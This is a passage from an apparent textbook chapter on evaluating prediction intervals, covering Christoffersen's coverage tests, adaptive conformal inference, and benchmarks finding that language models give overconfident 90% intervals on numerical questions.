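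34 ln(34/35) + ln(1/35) + ln(1/4) + 3 ln(3/4) = -6.79.

With a single miss rate of 4/39 it is

35 ln(35/39) + 4 ln(4/39) = -12.90.

Twice the difference is 12.2, far above the threshold of 3.84. That threshold is only approximate for such a short sequence, but counting leads to the same conclusion. Of the 91,390 ways to place four misses among 40 days, only 37 make the misses consecutive.

Adding the two test statistics gives a joint test, with a 5% threshold of 5.99. Christoffersen calls the property it tests conditional coverage, but here coverage is conditional on past hits and misses, not on the features x.

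The test compares only neighbouring days, so it can overlook longer patterns. If the intervals missed exactly every tenth day, the misses would be perfectly predictable, but the statistic for four isolated misses is only 0.9. The useless rule also passes both tests about as often as a perfect forecaster, because its misses are independent. As with rank tests, forecasts for several days ahead need a different version of the test.

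Comparing many series also reveals persistent errors. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, the neural model's 95% intervals had about the right coverage on average. They contained every observation in 57% of populations, but fewer than 80% of observations in 6%.

### Adaptive conformal inference

If misses cluster because conditions have changed, a method can respond by widening its sets. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by adjusting the level that the conformal method uses. On day t it returns a set with nominal level 1 - aₜ, and then updates

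aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(alpha - miss),

where "miss" is 1 or 0 and γ is the step size. A miss therefore enlarges the next set and a hit shrinks it slightly, as in the online correction of weather ensembles described earlier.

If aₜ falls below 0, the set is the whole line and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. The value therefore always stays between -γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T days gives

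final a - first a = γ(alpha × T - number of misses).

The left side is bounded, so dividing by γT shows that the share of misses approaches alpha. If a starts at 0.1, the share differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.005, this bound is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1.8 points after 10,000.

The proof makes no assumption about the data or the model, so it holds even when the model's predictions are bad. Suppose a broken sensor gives the model such bad data that every finite set misses. Each miss then pushes a below 0, the method returns the whole line for nine days until a is positive again, and the next set misses. Coverage is 90%, but it comes from nine infinite sets for every miss, which is almost exactly what the useless rule from the start of this section does.

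Less extreme failures depend on the step size. With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row take a from 0.1 to -0.08, and at least the next eight sets are infinite. With γ = 0.005, it takes 20 misses in a row to get from a 90% set to a 99% set, so the sets may be too small for weeks after a sudden change. Extra hits in calm periods can then offset extra misses in turbulent ones. Coverage over short windows and the share of infinite sets show whether either problem is occurring.

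### Asking language models for 90% intervals

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used coverage and the interval score to test 11 language models in April 2026. Its 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025, were generated from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's documented knowledge cutoff. Each model gave 90% intervals in three settings: with the question alone, with background information, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles.

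No model reached 90% coverage. With the search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. The standard error for 79.1% on 1,000 independent questions is about 1.3 points, so chance doesn't explain the shortfall.

The answers ranged from fractions to very large numbers, so Qin and Andriushchenko applied the interval score to logarithms. An interval from 100 to 200 then has length ln 2, or 0.69. If the answer is 220, the interval misses by ln 1.1, or 0.095, and the score is 0.69 + 20 × 0.095 = 2.6. Multiplying the interval and the answer by the same positive number doesn't change the score. Taking logarithms doesn't change which quantiles are best, but it works only for positive numbers.

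GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had similar coverage, 74.6% and 75.3%, but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% coverage and a relatively poor score, which the paper attributes to wide intervals that still missed. The score alone doesn't establish this, because a few narrow intervals that miss by a large factor could also produce a poor score.

Leaving the confidence level out of the prompt also lowered GPT-5.4's coverage from 75% to 68% and worsened its score from 7.3 to 11.4.

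To study the effect of reasoning effort, they used the setting with background information:

| Model | Coverage at low / medium / high effort | Score at low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% / 78.4% / 76.0% | 7.43 / 6.97 / 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% / 69.7% / 72.6% | 7.45 / 7.05 / 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% / 71.4% / 72.7% | 8.35 / 8.12 / 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% / not available / 65.0% | 8.62 / not available / 8.29 |

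More effort clearly helped Opus 4.5, but the changes for GPT-5.1 are small enough to be due to chance. A score of 7 is poor in absolute terms. With natural logarithms, an interval that always contained the answer would score 7 if its upper end were about 1,100 times its lower end.

Coverage also fell as the answers got larger. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when the answer was above 100,000. Because this comparison groups cases by outcome, it is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the overall coverage rate.

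These models date from 2025 and early 2026. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, published in November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues tested 24 models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of their tests used FreeCiv, a strategy game about competing civilisations. They paused eight games at turn 60, gave the models a written report on each, and asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of quantities such as a civilisation's later population. They then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers, which gave a distribution of outcomes to compare with each forecast.

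The intervals from the 5% to the 95% point contained between 22% and 77% of the simulated outcomes. Lee and colleagues caution that intervals can miss because they are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. At 150 turns ahead, the models had underestimated how much the civilisations would grow, and 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75% points, when at most 25% should have.

The figures are not directly comparable with those from QuantSightBench because the questions were different and Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it. All the outcomes also came from only eight starting positions. The written report left out part of the game's state, but that does not generally justify low coverage, since a calibrated forecaster with less information gives wider intervals.

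### Stated intervals and repeated sampling

Instead of asking a language model for an interval, a user can ask it for a single number many times and treat the answers as samples. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) did this with ten runs per case and scored them with the CRPS. Samples allow more checks than a stated interval, including rank histograms, but ten are too few for a 90% interval, which needs at least 19.

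Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a language model generates a number piece by piece. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) drew 100 samples for each of many time series. They then trained a small network to predict the quantiles of those samples from the language model's internal activity, so that a new series would need only one pass through the model. Because the network is trained to match the model's own distribution, even accurate predictions of its quantiles will be too narrow if that distribution is too narrow for the real outcomes.

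The spread of a model's samples may not match the interval the model gives. The spread depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words or digits. At a very low temperature, the samples are nearly identical no matter how uncertain the answer is.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, compared stated intervals with the model's probabilities for different answers, which they read directly instead of sampling. The questions asked for rough estimates as powers of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models were small and are now old. For GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

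| Nominal level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, from probabilities | Score, stated | Score, from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The stated intervals covered about the same share of answers whether the prompt asked for 90% or 99%. The probabilities gave much better coverage at every level but a worse interval score at 90%, which coverage alone would not have shown.

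Epstein and colleagues suggest that on each query a model uses only a random slice of its full distribution as if it were the whole. If so, a user could ask for the 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. They prove that this recovers the right quantiles of the full distribution if their hypothesis is true. The conformal correction, which adjusts the stated intervals using questions with known answers, doesn't depend on that hypothesis. It lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals from 27.9 to 20.8.
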